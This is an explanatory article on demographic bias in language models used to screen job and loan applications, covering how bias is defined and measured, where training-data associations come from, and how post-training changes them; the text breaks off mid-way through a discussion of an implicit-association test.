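# Demographic bias in language-model decisions on hiring and lending, and why removing sensitive fields does not remove it

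## How language models judge applications, and what counts as bias

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, shows demographic bias when it treats applicants differently according to race, sex, age or another demographic trait, or makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The question arises mainly in hiring and lending, where firms reject many people based on a written application.

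The law forbids basing hiring and lending decisions on certain characteristics, such as race and sex, which are called *protected attributes*. Most applications contain a few *sensitive fields*, which state a protected attribute or name the person, such as sex, nationality and the name itself. *Redaction* means deleting these fields before a person or model judges the application. It keeps the model from seeing those fields, but the rest of the application still carries information about the same attributes. A neighbourhood, a college or a spoken language can each be a *proxy*, a remaining piece of information that helps indicate a protected attribute. How strong these signals are, and whether models act on them, are empirical questions. Answering them requires being clear about what a model does with an application and what "bias" means.

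### From text to a judgment

A large language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Developers build one in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. In *post-training*, developers use example answers, preference ratings and rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Neither stage need involve judging applicants. The employer or lender sets that task in a prompt, which typically contains an instruction, the details of the job or loan, and the application.

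The simplest form of judgment is a yes or a no. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told models to act as a hiring manager, gave them a job posting and one candidate's profile, and asked for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", on whether to offer a phone screen. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero, so that the model always chose the most probable word and gave the same answer to the same input.

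An audit of yes-or-no decisions detects a shift in the model's probability of "yes" only if the shift crosses the decision threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the probability is 0.93 when the profile carries one name and 0.88 when it carries another. Both candidates get an interview. If the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.47, the shift is the same size, but one candidate loses the interview.

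A numerical answer shows more differences in how a model treats applicants than a yes-or-no answer does. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) told several models that a man with a given credit score, between 500 and 850, wanted a loan. They asked whether the bank should approve it in one version and what interest rate he should get in another. A formal grammar restricted the output to "yes" or "no" in the first version and to a number in the second. Employers can likewise ask for a score out of ten or a hundred for each résumé.

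In a ranking, the model receives several applications at once and puts them in order. An applicant's place depends on the other applications, and an arbitrary preference between two nearly equal candidates can decide which one a recruiter looks at.

Matching software may generate no text at all. It uses a language model to convert the résumé into a long list of numbers, $u$, and the job advertisement into another, $v$, and then computes how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

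$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert \, \lVert v\rVert}$$

The firm shortlists the résumés with the highest values. $u$ depends on everything in the résumé, including the hobbies and street address as well as the work history.

Lenders in the United States must also give reasons when they deny an application, and a model can generate those too. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave models real mortgage applications and asked for a decision and, for each denial, the applicable reasons from the nine standard codes that lenders report to the government. The codes cover debt-to-income ratio, employment history, credit history, collateral, insufficient cash, unverifiable information, an incomplete application, denial of mortgage insurance, and "other". Applicants who want to try again use the reasons they were given to decide what to fix.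 Two groups with the same denial rate can therefore still fare unequally if one more often gets a longer list of reasons, or gets "other", which doesn't tell applicants what to fix.

### How far employers and lenders use them

Surveys of adoption count almost anything as AI, so a high figure is little evidence of how often a language model makes decisions. SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. HR departments used AI in 39% of their organisations, and used it for recruiting in 27%. Among the largest organisations, 60% used it somewhere in HR. Much of this use is clerical, such as extracting résumé entries into a database, scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements. But SHRM (2026) also lists résumé screening and candidate matching, which involve judging people, among the common uses.

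It is harder to establish whether a person still reviews rejected candidates. In CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 6% of hiring managers said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* reports that three in four companies let AI reject candidates without human review, about half of them only at the first résumé screen. Both figures come from commercial surveys, and the wide gap between them suggests that the answer depends mostly on who is asked and how.

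The official figures for banking are better, and they point to a much smaller role for language models. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI. The European Central Bank put the share at more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision in early 2026. Both figures cover any kind of AI, used for any purpose. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of surveyed financial firms were piloting or using AI in credit risk and underwriting. Pilots and development work made up most of the activity in nearly every use other than software and fraud detection.

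In 2025, European supervisors held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that none of the 13 used generative AI, the class that includes chat models, for that purpose. The banks' reasons were development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) add that the banks mainly used models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of splits on fields such as income. They also warn against generalising from so small a sample. For most loans the software supported a human decision, but banks often automated small retail loans from start to finish. At some banks, "human in the loop" meant only that an employee would explain the decision to a customer who asked.

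Evidence from elsewhere is consistent with this but thinner. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that foundation models, the general-purpose class that includes language models, made up 17% of AI uses, a figure now two years old. In the United States, the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, listed credit decisions among the uses of AI in finance in 2025 but gave no share. Agarwal and colleagues cite an adoption rate of 38% among mortgage lenders in 2024, with most adopters buying third-party tools for sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. Cook and Kazinnik concede that lenders generally do not let a language model make the decision directly, and they present their experiment as a worst case.

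An experiment in which a chat model approves or refuses a mortgage reflects what lenders could do more than what most of them do. Using language models to screen résumés is closer to current practice. In both hiring and lending, a language model can also influence a decision it does not make, by summarising a file or extracting facts that a person or a conventional scoring model then relies on.

### How people decide without the models

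A gap in a model's decisions is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for human decisions. For hiring, these figures come from *paired tests*, which submit two applications that differ only in one cue to group membership and compare the decisions. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known one in 2004. They answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés under names common among either white or Black Americans. The white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over the rate of about 6.5% for the Black-sounding names.

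In a 2022 paper, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gao and colleagues report the resulting gap as 1.6 points in favour of white-sounding names, after adjustment for employer and occupation.

The researchers wrote the résumés themselves, so differences in qualification cannot explain these gaps. However, a callback is only the first step towards a job, and a first name can suggest social class as well as race, so names do not perfectly isolate the effect of race.

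Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, US lenders report nearly every mortgage application, along with its outcome and the applicant's race and ethnicity where known. In *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, García and Garriga (2026) computed denial rates for people buying a home to live in. Agarwal and colleagues quote rates for a narrower set of loans, conventional ones, which lack the government backing that Black and Hispanic buyers rely on more often.

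| Applicants | Home purchase loans, 2024 (García and Garriga) | Conventional first-lien purchase loans, 2023 (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| Black | 27.2% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 21.0% | 12.0% (Hispanic White) |
| Asian | 10.1% | 9.0% |

Denial rates depend heavily on who counts as an applicant. García and Garriga divide denials by the sum of denials and completed loans, which gives 15.1% for all groups together in 2024. If people who withdrew or turned down an approved loan also count as applicants, the same 526,000 denials give a rate of about 12%. The FFIEC (2026), the council of US banking regulators, released the records for 2025 in June 2026, but its announcement contains no rates by race.

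These are raw rates, and applicants differ in income, debt and down payment. When García and Garriga compared applicants to the same lender with similar finances from 2018 to 2024, Black applicants were still 7.8 percentage points more likely than white applicants to be denied. The public records omit credit scores, savings and job stability, all of which lenders see, so this remaining gap does not measure discrimination, and García and Garriga do not claim that it does. The share of the raw gap explained by the recorded finances is also unsettled. The working paper's introduction gives a maximum of 30%, while its abstract and that of the version published in May, *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (2026), give a maximum of 41%.

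Accounting for credit scores does not seem to eliminate the gap. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of the confidential version of the records, in which disparities persisted after researchers accounted for credit score, income, debt, loan amount and the size of the loan relative to the property's value.

The records also miss people who drop out before a lender decides. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than white borrowers to end up with an incomplete application, after controlling for applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood. The records also exclude people who never apply because they can see that they cannot afford the payments. Richardson (2026), in *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*, thinks this group is growing.

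### Three meanings of bias

The résumé experiments and the mortgage records measure different things, but people call both bias. A third meaning of the word concerns mistakes. To define all three, let $x$ be the contents of an application apart from the group cue, let $A$ and $B$ be two groups, and let $D$ be 1 if the screener accepts the application and 0 if it rejects it.

The *counterfactual gap* is the difference in decisions when only the group cue changes. Over $n$ applications it is

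$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[D(x_i,A)-D(x_i,B)\big]$$

Only pairs whose two versions get different decisions contribute to the sum. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model now of historical interest, on 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs, only the version with the white-sounding name got a "yes", and in 443, only the version with the Black-sounding name did. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs.

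This kind of average can be zero even when names affect decisions. If the counts had been 700 and 700, the gap would have been zero, but 1,400 decisions would still have depended on the name. Cook and Kazinnik use a stricter standard, under which a model is unbiased only if it gives identical responses to identical financial data in every case, whatever the application indicates about the applicant's group.

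The *outcome gap* is the difference between groups' acceptance rates across a real or realistic pool of applicants, with all their actual differences left in:

$$P(D=1\mid A)-P(D=1\mid B)$$

US practice often expresses the gap in selection rates as an *adverse impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and treats a value below 0.8 as a warning sign. When most applicants are approved, the ratio can miss large differences in denial rates. In the 2024 mortgage figures, lenders denied Black applicants at more than twice the white rate. Yet they approved 72.8% of Black applicants and 89.9% of Asian applicants, the most-approved of the four groups, which gives a ratio of 0.81, just above the warning level.

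*Unequal accuracy* means that the screener makes more errors about one group than about another. It brings in a new quantity, $Y$, which is 1 if the applicant would in fact do the job well or repay the loan. One then compares how many of the good applicants in each group the screener accepts,

$$P(D=1\mid Y=1,A)-P(D=1\mid Y=1,B),$$

and makes the same comparison for the bad ones, with $Y=0$. The difficulty is practical. Nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have worked out, and an invented applicant has no $Y$ at all.

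Three invented screeners show how far these measures come apart. Each faces 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| Screener | Counterfactual gap | Taken from A and B | Adverse impact ratio | Good applicants taken, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes everyone with a degree | 0 | 60%, 40% | 0.67 | depends on who is good |
| Sets a lower bar for group B | 17.5 points towards B | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | depends on who is good |
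| Takes everyone without a career break | 0 | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 90%, 60% |

In the first row, 60 members of group A and 40 members of group B hold degrees. Changing the group on any application doesn't change the decision, because the rule doesn't use group. The screener would therefore pass a paired test, even though its shortlist would have three members of group A for every two of group B.

The second screener uses a test score. In group A, 50 people score 70 or more. In group B, only 30 do, and another 20 score between 60 and 69, so the firm sets the bar at 70 for A and 60 for B. This puts 50 people from each group on the shortlist, but the paired test now finds a gap. If 15 members of group A also score between 60 and 69, then together with the 20 from group B, 35 of the 200 applicants (17.5%) would be shortlisted as members of B but rejected as members of A.

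The third screener would pass both checks. Half of each group has no career break, and half of each group would do the job well. In group A, 45 of the 50 people selected are good applicants, and the firm misses five others. In group B, people interrupt their careers for reasons that have less to do with ability, such as child care, so only 30 of the 50 selected are good applicants and 20 others are rejected. A good applicant therefore has a 90% chance of being selected in group A and a 60% chance in group B, even though both groups face the same rule and have the same selection rate.

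Even a perfect screener cannot satisfy all three standards at once when the groups differ in the quality it screens for. Suppose two groups have the same number of applicants, but for whatever historical reason, 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would do the job well. A screener that selects exactly those people has an adverse impact ratio of 40/60, or 0.67. To select 50 from each group instead, it would have to reject at least ten qualified applicants from A and accept at least ten unqualified ones from B.

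US law has two concepts that correspond roughly to the first two measures. *Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, which a paired test checks for. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. An outcome gap is evidence of the unequal burden, but not of whether the practice is justified. With the same ratio of 0.67, the degree rule above might be defensible at a hospital hiring surgeons but hard to defend at a warehouse. Unequal accuracy doesn't fit neatly under either concept.

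Whether redaction reduces bias depends on which measure is used. Deleting the name from an application guarantees that the name itself cannot produce a counterfactual gap, but it does not change the outcome gap of the degree rule, because that rule never depended on a name.

The counterfactual gap depends on what is counted as part of $x$ and what is counted as the group cue, so the same model can have a gap under one choice and none under another. Gao and colleagues change the name and hold schools and employers fixed. Agarwal and colleagues never mention the applicant's race, but replace the home's census tract with another in the same metropolitan area that has a different racial make-up and nearly the same relative income. A lender might object that a neighbourhood provides legitimate information about the property. A critic might object that schools and employers already reflect unequal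 chances, so holding them fixed takes those chances as given.

### When the gap favours a disadvantaged group

Gao and colleagues found that several models from 2024 onward accept identical résumés somewhat more often when the name sounds Black than when it sounds white. Is that a bias?

Gao and colleagues think that a screener that systematically favours one group, in either direction, fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. The counterfactual gap can be positive or negative, and neither is treated as better. The definition of disparate treatment also applies equally whichever group is favoured. An applicant who would have had an interview under another name did not cause the history that the preference might offset, and it does not help him that his group does well on average.

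The opposite answer is that identical résumés may not indicate identical ability. If members of one group had to overcome more to reach the same credentials, a screener that treats identical résumés identically underrates that group. In the test-score example, suppose that people from group B who score in the sixties do the job as well as people from group A who score in the seventies. A single bar at 70 then rejects applicants from B who are as able as some of those it accepts from A, and the two bars correct that error. A similar argument applies to the hiring process as a whole. If human recruiters lean a point or two towards white-sounding names, a model that leans the other way at an earlier stage may leave the final outcome closer to even.

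Both versions depend on facts that a paired test cannot supply. An audit with invented applicants can show that a preference exists, but not that it corrects anything, because it contains no information about who would have done the job well. There is also some reason to doubt that these preferences are corrections. A deliberate correction would be sized to match a measured distortion, but the preferences that Gao and colleagues measured range from undetectable to three points on the same applications, depending on the model. That looks more like a by-product of training than a remedy. This weakens the case for these particular models but not the principle, since an employer with good performance data could in theory set the correction properly and would then face only the objection about the individual applicant.

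Cook and Kazinnik avoid the dispute by separating bias from fairness. They define bias as any change in a model's response when group membership changes, whatever the cause. They leave aside fairness, which they treat as a wider moral question, and note that a model can be unfair without being biased in their sense. Under their definition, a preference for Black-sounding names is a bias, but whether it is also unjust remains open. The drawback is that calling a model biased in this sense is not yet a criticism, though most people who use the word mean it as one.

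## Associations a model learns from its training text

If a paired test finds a gap, it comes from the model's training or from the instructions and data that the deploying firm supplies, since no engineer writes a rule about names or groups into a language model. Pretraining provides most of the text that a model processes, so it is the natural place to start looking for the cause.

### How predicting words creates associations

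At each position in a pretraining passage, the training program takes the probability $p$ that the model gave the actual next word and computes a penalty, or *loss*, of $-\log_2 p$. It then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to increase $p$, and it repeats this process trillions of times.

Suppose that in the corpus, the words "the nurse said that" lead to "she" 80% of the time and to "he" 20% of the time. If the model gives "she" a probability of $p$ and "he" the rest, its average loss is

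$$-0.8\log_2 p - 0.2\log_2(1-p)$$

The loss is 1 bit at $p=0.5$, which ignores the association. It falls to its minimum of 0.72 bits at $p=0.8$, the proportion in the corpus, and rises to 0.92 at $p=0.95$. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the corpus, and penalises exaggerating them as well as ignoring them.

A model learns stereotypes in the same way that it learns facts and rules of grammar. The kind of adjustment that connects "Paris" with "France" also connects a nationality with laziness if enough writers have put the two together. The model uses the same parameters for every kind of text, so an association from novels or forum posts could affect how it processes a résumé.

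A standard measure of how strongly two words go together is *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

$$\text{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Here $P(u)$ and $P(v)$ are the shares of sentences that contain each word, and $P(u,v)$ is the share that contain both. In a sample of a million sentences, 2,000 might contain "nurse" and 100,000 might contain "she". If the words were unrelated, 200 sentences would contain both. If 800 do, four times as many as expected, the PMI is 2 bits. If "he" occurs in 150,000 sentences, the expected number that also contain "nurse" is 300. If only 150 do, the PMI is −1 bit. The difference of 3 bits means that "nurse" is associated with "she" eight times as strongly as with "he", after allowing for how common each pronoun is. PMI depends only on which words occur together, so "she is not a nurse" counts as much as "she is a nurse".

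Researchers found such patterns well before chat models existed. Word embeddings, a technique of the 2010s, represented each word as one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appeared near it. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that using these numbers to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" could produce "homemaker". Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan reported human-like biases in embeddings in 2017, and a year later Nikhil Garg and colleagues used embeddings to trace a century of gender and ethnic stereotypes. Current models compute a new representation for each word in each context, so these results don't describe them directly, but they still learn from which words appear together.

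### When the associations appear

If models learn stereotypes the way they learn other word patterns, they should acquire them while learning to predict text, and the strength of those stereotypes should reflect the training text. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions on more than 780 checkpoints, copies of models saved at different points in training. The checkpoints came from families of small models whose developers publish both the checkpoints and the training text, including OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the older Pythia.

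The main tests for these associations, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, use paired sentences. In one pair, the first sentence says that old people can't learn new tricks, and the second says the same of young people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length.

In the billion-parameter model OLMo 2 1B, the CrowS-Pairs score rose most sharply in the first 130,000 of 1.9 million pretraining steps (about 7%). Scores for individual checkpoints suggest that much of the change came even sooner. By step 10,000, about 0.5% of the way through, the overall score had moved nearly two-thirds of the way to its final value.

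| CrowS-Pairs category (number of pairs) | Untrained | Step 10,000 | End of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (320) | 56.9% | 59.7% | 64.7% |
| Race or colour (508) | 52.6% | 55.5% | 59.4% |
| Socioeconomic status (190) | 47.4% | 67.9% | 71.1% |
| Religion (111) | 20.7% | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| All categories (1,677) | 46.1% | 54.9% | 59.7% |

An untrained model has random parameters and cannot have learned a stereotype, yet it scores 57% on gender and 21% on religion. The wording of the sentences must produce these scores, so 50% is not a reliable neutral point. Training raised the religion score by more than 22 points, to 43%, which would look like a preference against stereotypes if compared with 50%. It raised the gender score by only eight points, to 65%, so comparing that score with 50% would overstate the bias that training added.

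To connect the scores with the corpus, Yahia and colleagues computed pointwise mutual information (PMI) from how often words appeared within 40 words of each other. For a pair of sentences about Italians, for example, they compared how strongly "Italy" was associated with "lazy" and with "diligent". They checked whether pairs with larger differences in the corpus also drew more stereotyped responses, holding word frequency and sentence length constant. The untrained models showed no correlation. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was positive and statistically significant in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both sets of sentences.

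Yahia and colleagues also report that bias scores rose along with skill at predicting the last word of a passage, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.96 across checkpoints. This is weaker evidence, because any two quantities that climb early and then level off will correlate. The researchers conjecture that models pick up stereotypes because stereotypes are frequent word patterns.

Editing the corpus gives firmer evidence of cause and effect. In *Pythia* (2023), Stella Biderman and colleagues changed the gender of pronouns in the last part of the training data and retrained their models on it, which reduced gender bias. They could replay the same text in the same order, so any change in the models had to come from the pronouns. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a newer family of models, but with pronouns swapped only in documents that mention stereotyped professions.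 The swap reduced how much better the models did on sentences that fit the stereotype, for both male and female professions and at both model sizes.

Chance also affects a model's bias scores. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, but their physical appearance scores ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. Yahia and colleagues conclude that an overall score can hide large differences within a category. However, the physical appearance category has only 72 pairs, and ten models choosing at random in each pair would typically have scores spread about as widely.

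Models trained on 25 different mixes of text all favoured the stereotype in more than half of the pairs, with scores of 52.0% to 59.7% on CrowS-Pairs and 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. Removing Reddit, a suspected source of bias, moved the overall score from 56.2% to 56.3% on the first test and from 61.0% to 60.4% on the second. Both changes are well within the margins of error of about two points either way. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but race scores moved in opposite directions.

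### Whether the model exaggerates the skew

In theory, a model that minimises its loss matches its training corpus without exaggerating it. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tested this for gender and occupation in *How Far Can Bias Go?*. They used Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion words and word fragments, and OLMo 7B, a 2024 model trained on it and now two generations old.

One study sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted how often female and male words, such as "she" and "him", appeared in the same sentence as the job title. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations, led by "homemaker" at 85% female. Women's share was generally lower in the text than in the American workforce.

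Thaler and colleagues then had the model continue 23 openings about a worker in each occupation, such as a sentence about a typical day, and kept the continuations that used words of only one gender. Women's share was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than in the corpus. It fell by 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry and by 12.6 among healthcare practitioners, and it rose only in cleaning. They call this amplification, but the model shifted nearly all kinds of work towards men, including personal care, rather than exaggerating stereotypes in both directions.

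The counting method may explain part of the shift. Suppose that 40% of the gendered words in texts about some occupation are female, and that each text contains two such words, independent of each other. Then 16% of texts have two female words, 36% have two male ones, and the rest are mixed and excluded from the count. Women's share of the remaining texts is 31%, even though the model has not exaggerated the imbalance. Real texts tend to follow one person, which reduces the distortion, but the method would still make male-leaning occupations look more male than they are in the texts.

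Pretrained models can also lean towards women. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found that OLMo 3, before any post-training, overrepresented women relative to US labour statistics in nearly all of 84 occupations. Post-training raised the share of women further in both generations of OLMo.

### How the text becomes skewed

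One cause of these associations is who writes the training text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It made up 0.18% of documents in the corpus with the lightest filtering and 0.007% in another large one. The Black share of the US population, about 14%, is not a fair benchmark for these figures, because not all Black Americans speak this variety, many who speak it write differently, and much English text comes from other countries.

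Even these low figures are probably too high. An automated classifier picked out the documents. When three native speakers checked samples from C4, a widely used corpus from 2020, they found features of African American Language in fewer than half. They judged 51% of the texts with such features unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the language on social media. A model trained on C4 therefore learns partly from imitations of the group's speech.

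What people write about each group also matters. Thaler and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. Writers also tend to mention what is unusual, and have more reason to specify "male nurse" than "female nurse", so word counts can overstate or understate how common something is. In C4, about 12% of the documents classified as African American Language shared strings of words with hip-hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people write a job application. The native speakers also rated about a quarter of the texts they checked as stereotyping, but this figure is weak evidence because they agreed with each other on that question no more than chance would predict.

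Developers then filter the text they have collected. The developers of the C4 dataset removed every page that contained a word on a block list. Deas and colleagues report that this filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as African American Language.

Later filters usually rely on a classifier trained to distinguish a reference set of good texts from ordinary web pages. Developers score every document with it and keep the top few percent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2022 finding by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues that filters using Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, as their reference favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Such classifiers can also pick up features unrelated to quality, such as a document's length (*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2025).

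Deas and colleagues tested 16 more recent filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the mainstream English of white Americans. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their reference texts, so a formal reference set alone does not explain the pattern. Most of the filters also rated transcripts of everyday Black speech above tweets and lyrics. Such transcripts are scarce online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filtering.

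Quality filters do not reliably remove prejudice. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that most sentences flagged as harmful remained after quality filtering. Yahia and colleagues found that keeping only the top 10% of documents by one quality classifier raised the score on CrowS-Pairs, a test for stereotyping in language models, by 3.7 points with one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 with another.

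The largest improvement came from keeping only the top 3% of a corpus, as ranked by a classifier for educational text. This cut the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0%, though the StereoSet score fell by only two points. But such strict filtering can also remove nearly all of a group's own writing. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus built this way, had the smallest share of African American Language of any corpus Deas and colleagues examined, at 0.0009%.

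### From associations to decisions

The pronoun experiments show that changing a small model's training text changes its word associations. To conclude that the training text also changes who gets a job or a loan, we have to assume that large commercial models behave like small ones and that associations in sentences predict choices between applicants.

There is little evidence for the first assumption. The largest model that Yahia and colleagues studied has 13 billion parameters, and the companies behind the leading commercial models keep their training data secret. Bias can also change with model size. According to *Seq vs Seq* (2025), larger models choose female pronouns more often, though they still favor male ones. That trend also comes from small models, so it may not hold for a model many times bigger.

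Most of the evidence is against the second assumption. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that bias in word embeddings did not correlate with bias in the applications that used them. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested ten language models on two tasks that involve allocating something scarce. They similarly found that common bias metrics, such as the average difference between groups' scores, did not reliably capture disparities in who was selected. One reason is that selection depends on the top of the ranking. If a firm interviews three of 100 applicants, two groups can have the same average score while all three interviews go to one of them.

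Tests that resemble real decisions also work poorly on small models. When Yahia and colleagues gave OLMo 2 1B and 7B multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, the models tended to pick particular answer letters regardless of the question. This may have pushed their measured bias towards zero, whatever associations they had learned.

The closest link between a corpus statistic and a hiring outcome comes from software that matches résumés to job advertisements by representing both as lists of numbers. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions, and shortlisted the best-matching 10% for each job. They used three models built on Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. In the main experiment, they chose names to reflect the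 American population, which made the white names several times as frequent as the Black names in the Dolma text corpus. White names did significantly better in 85% of the tests and Black names in 9%. When they chose white names that were as rare in Dolma as the Black names, the pattern reversed, with Black names doing better in 52% of tests and white names in 22%.

This suggests that much of the original gap reflected how often the models had encountered a name. Such an effect would still disadvantage Black applicants, whose names will usually be the rarer ones in a real pool. But it is a different mechanism from the one PMI measures, which concerns the words around a name. The experiment also has weaknesses as a test of cause. Wilson and Caliskan used different white names in the two versions, and these may suggest different ages or social classes. They also had to use Dolma as a stand-in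 for Mistral's training data, which is proprietary.

A direct test would be to train two models on corpora that differ only in the words surrounding certain names, then give both models the same résumés. None of these studies attempted this, and it would be expensive because the models would have to be good enough to judge applications. There is even less evidence for lending, since none of the studies traces a corpus statistic through to a credit decision. A model might treat an address as a sign of risk because news reports often mention that area alongside poverty or crime, but this is still conjecture.

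## How later training and the deploying firm's setup change the bias

A model goes through post-training after pretraining, and the deploying firm then adds instructions and sometimes trains the model further on its own records. Each step can strengthen, weaken or reverse an association the model learned earlier.

### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers much as it learned to predict web text. In *preference training*, developers supply two answers to the same request and mark one as better. Training, commonly by direct preference optimisation (DPO), then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. In the last stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a high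 reward. For mathematics and programming, software can check the answer and assign the reward.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes a copy of its OLMo 3 model after each stage of training, which let Gadhia and colleagues track gender bias across the stages. They gave the seven-billion-parameter version a worker's occupation and level of education and had it write a story about that person. The profile left out gender, so the model had to supply one, and a second model identified it from names, titles and pronouns. The experiment covered 15 occupations and 9,600 stories.

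Every stage of post-training made female characters more likely than they were in the base model, the version before post-training. Gadhia and colleagues report the change in *odds*, the probability of a female character divided by the probability of a male one.

| Version of OLMo 3 | Odds of a woman, as a multiple of the base model's (95% interval) | Women's share, if the base model's were 50% |
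|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 (1.72 to 3.11) | 70% |
| After DPO | 2.77 (1.65 to 4.65) | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 (2.14 to 4.62) | 76% |

Most of the shift came with supervised fine-tuning, and the wide intervals leave the size of the later increases uncertain. A base model cannot reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a first-person description that ended with the opening of a story, but gave the later versions a direct request. This change in wording may explain some of the first increase.

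The fine-tuning examples mention women only slightly more often than men. In about 2.1 million pairs of requests and answers, female words occurred 7.7% more often than male ones. If the odds rose by the same proportion, a share of 50% would become 52%, not 70%. Mentions of the 15 occupations were also mostly male, which should have pushed the model the other way. So this shift is not explained by the model matching the proportions in the text, which accounts for much of what it learns in pretraining. The examples may instead teach a general way of writing about people, but Gadhia and colleagues did not test that explanation.

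The stereotypes about occupations remained. The odds that a secretary was female were about eight times the odds for an artist, and the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist.

When the profile did state the person's gender, the base model portrayed women slightly more favourably than men. Post-training made the portrayals of both less favourable, but the drop was smaller for women. These differences were small compared with those between occupations. In the base model, the gap between men and women was about a tenth of the gap between teachers and mechanics.

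A model that depicts more engineers as women will not necessarily select more women for engineering jobs. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) gives more direct evidence by comparing hiring decisions from pretrained and instruction-tuned models of the same architecture. Demographic details had small effects in the pretrained models and far larger ones after tuning. The models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates, who also gained the least from good credentials.

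This comparison suggests that post-training can create most of a hiring gap. However, a pretrained model may respond weakly to everything in a résumé because it has not learned to do the task, so a small demographic effect could reflect poor screening more than even-handedness. Even so, employers generally use the tuned versions, where the effects are larger.

### Models that pass direct tests

Developers use post-training partly to stop models from giving racist or sexist answers. Several researchers think this mostly hides the associations behind those answers without removing them.

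Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* with three standard tests on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. In one, they asked GPT-4 questions about people without giving it enough information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough. It correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. The other two tests also showed little difference in how it treated groups.

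They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. The model received a shuffled list of words and had to write one of two group labels after each. Let $a$ and $b$ be the labels, $X_a$ and $X_b$ the words that stereotypes link with each, and $N(a,X_a)$ the number of words from $X_a$ that the model labelled $a$. The bias score is

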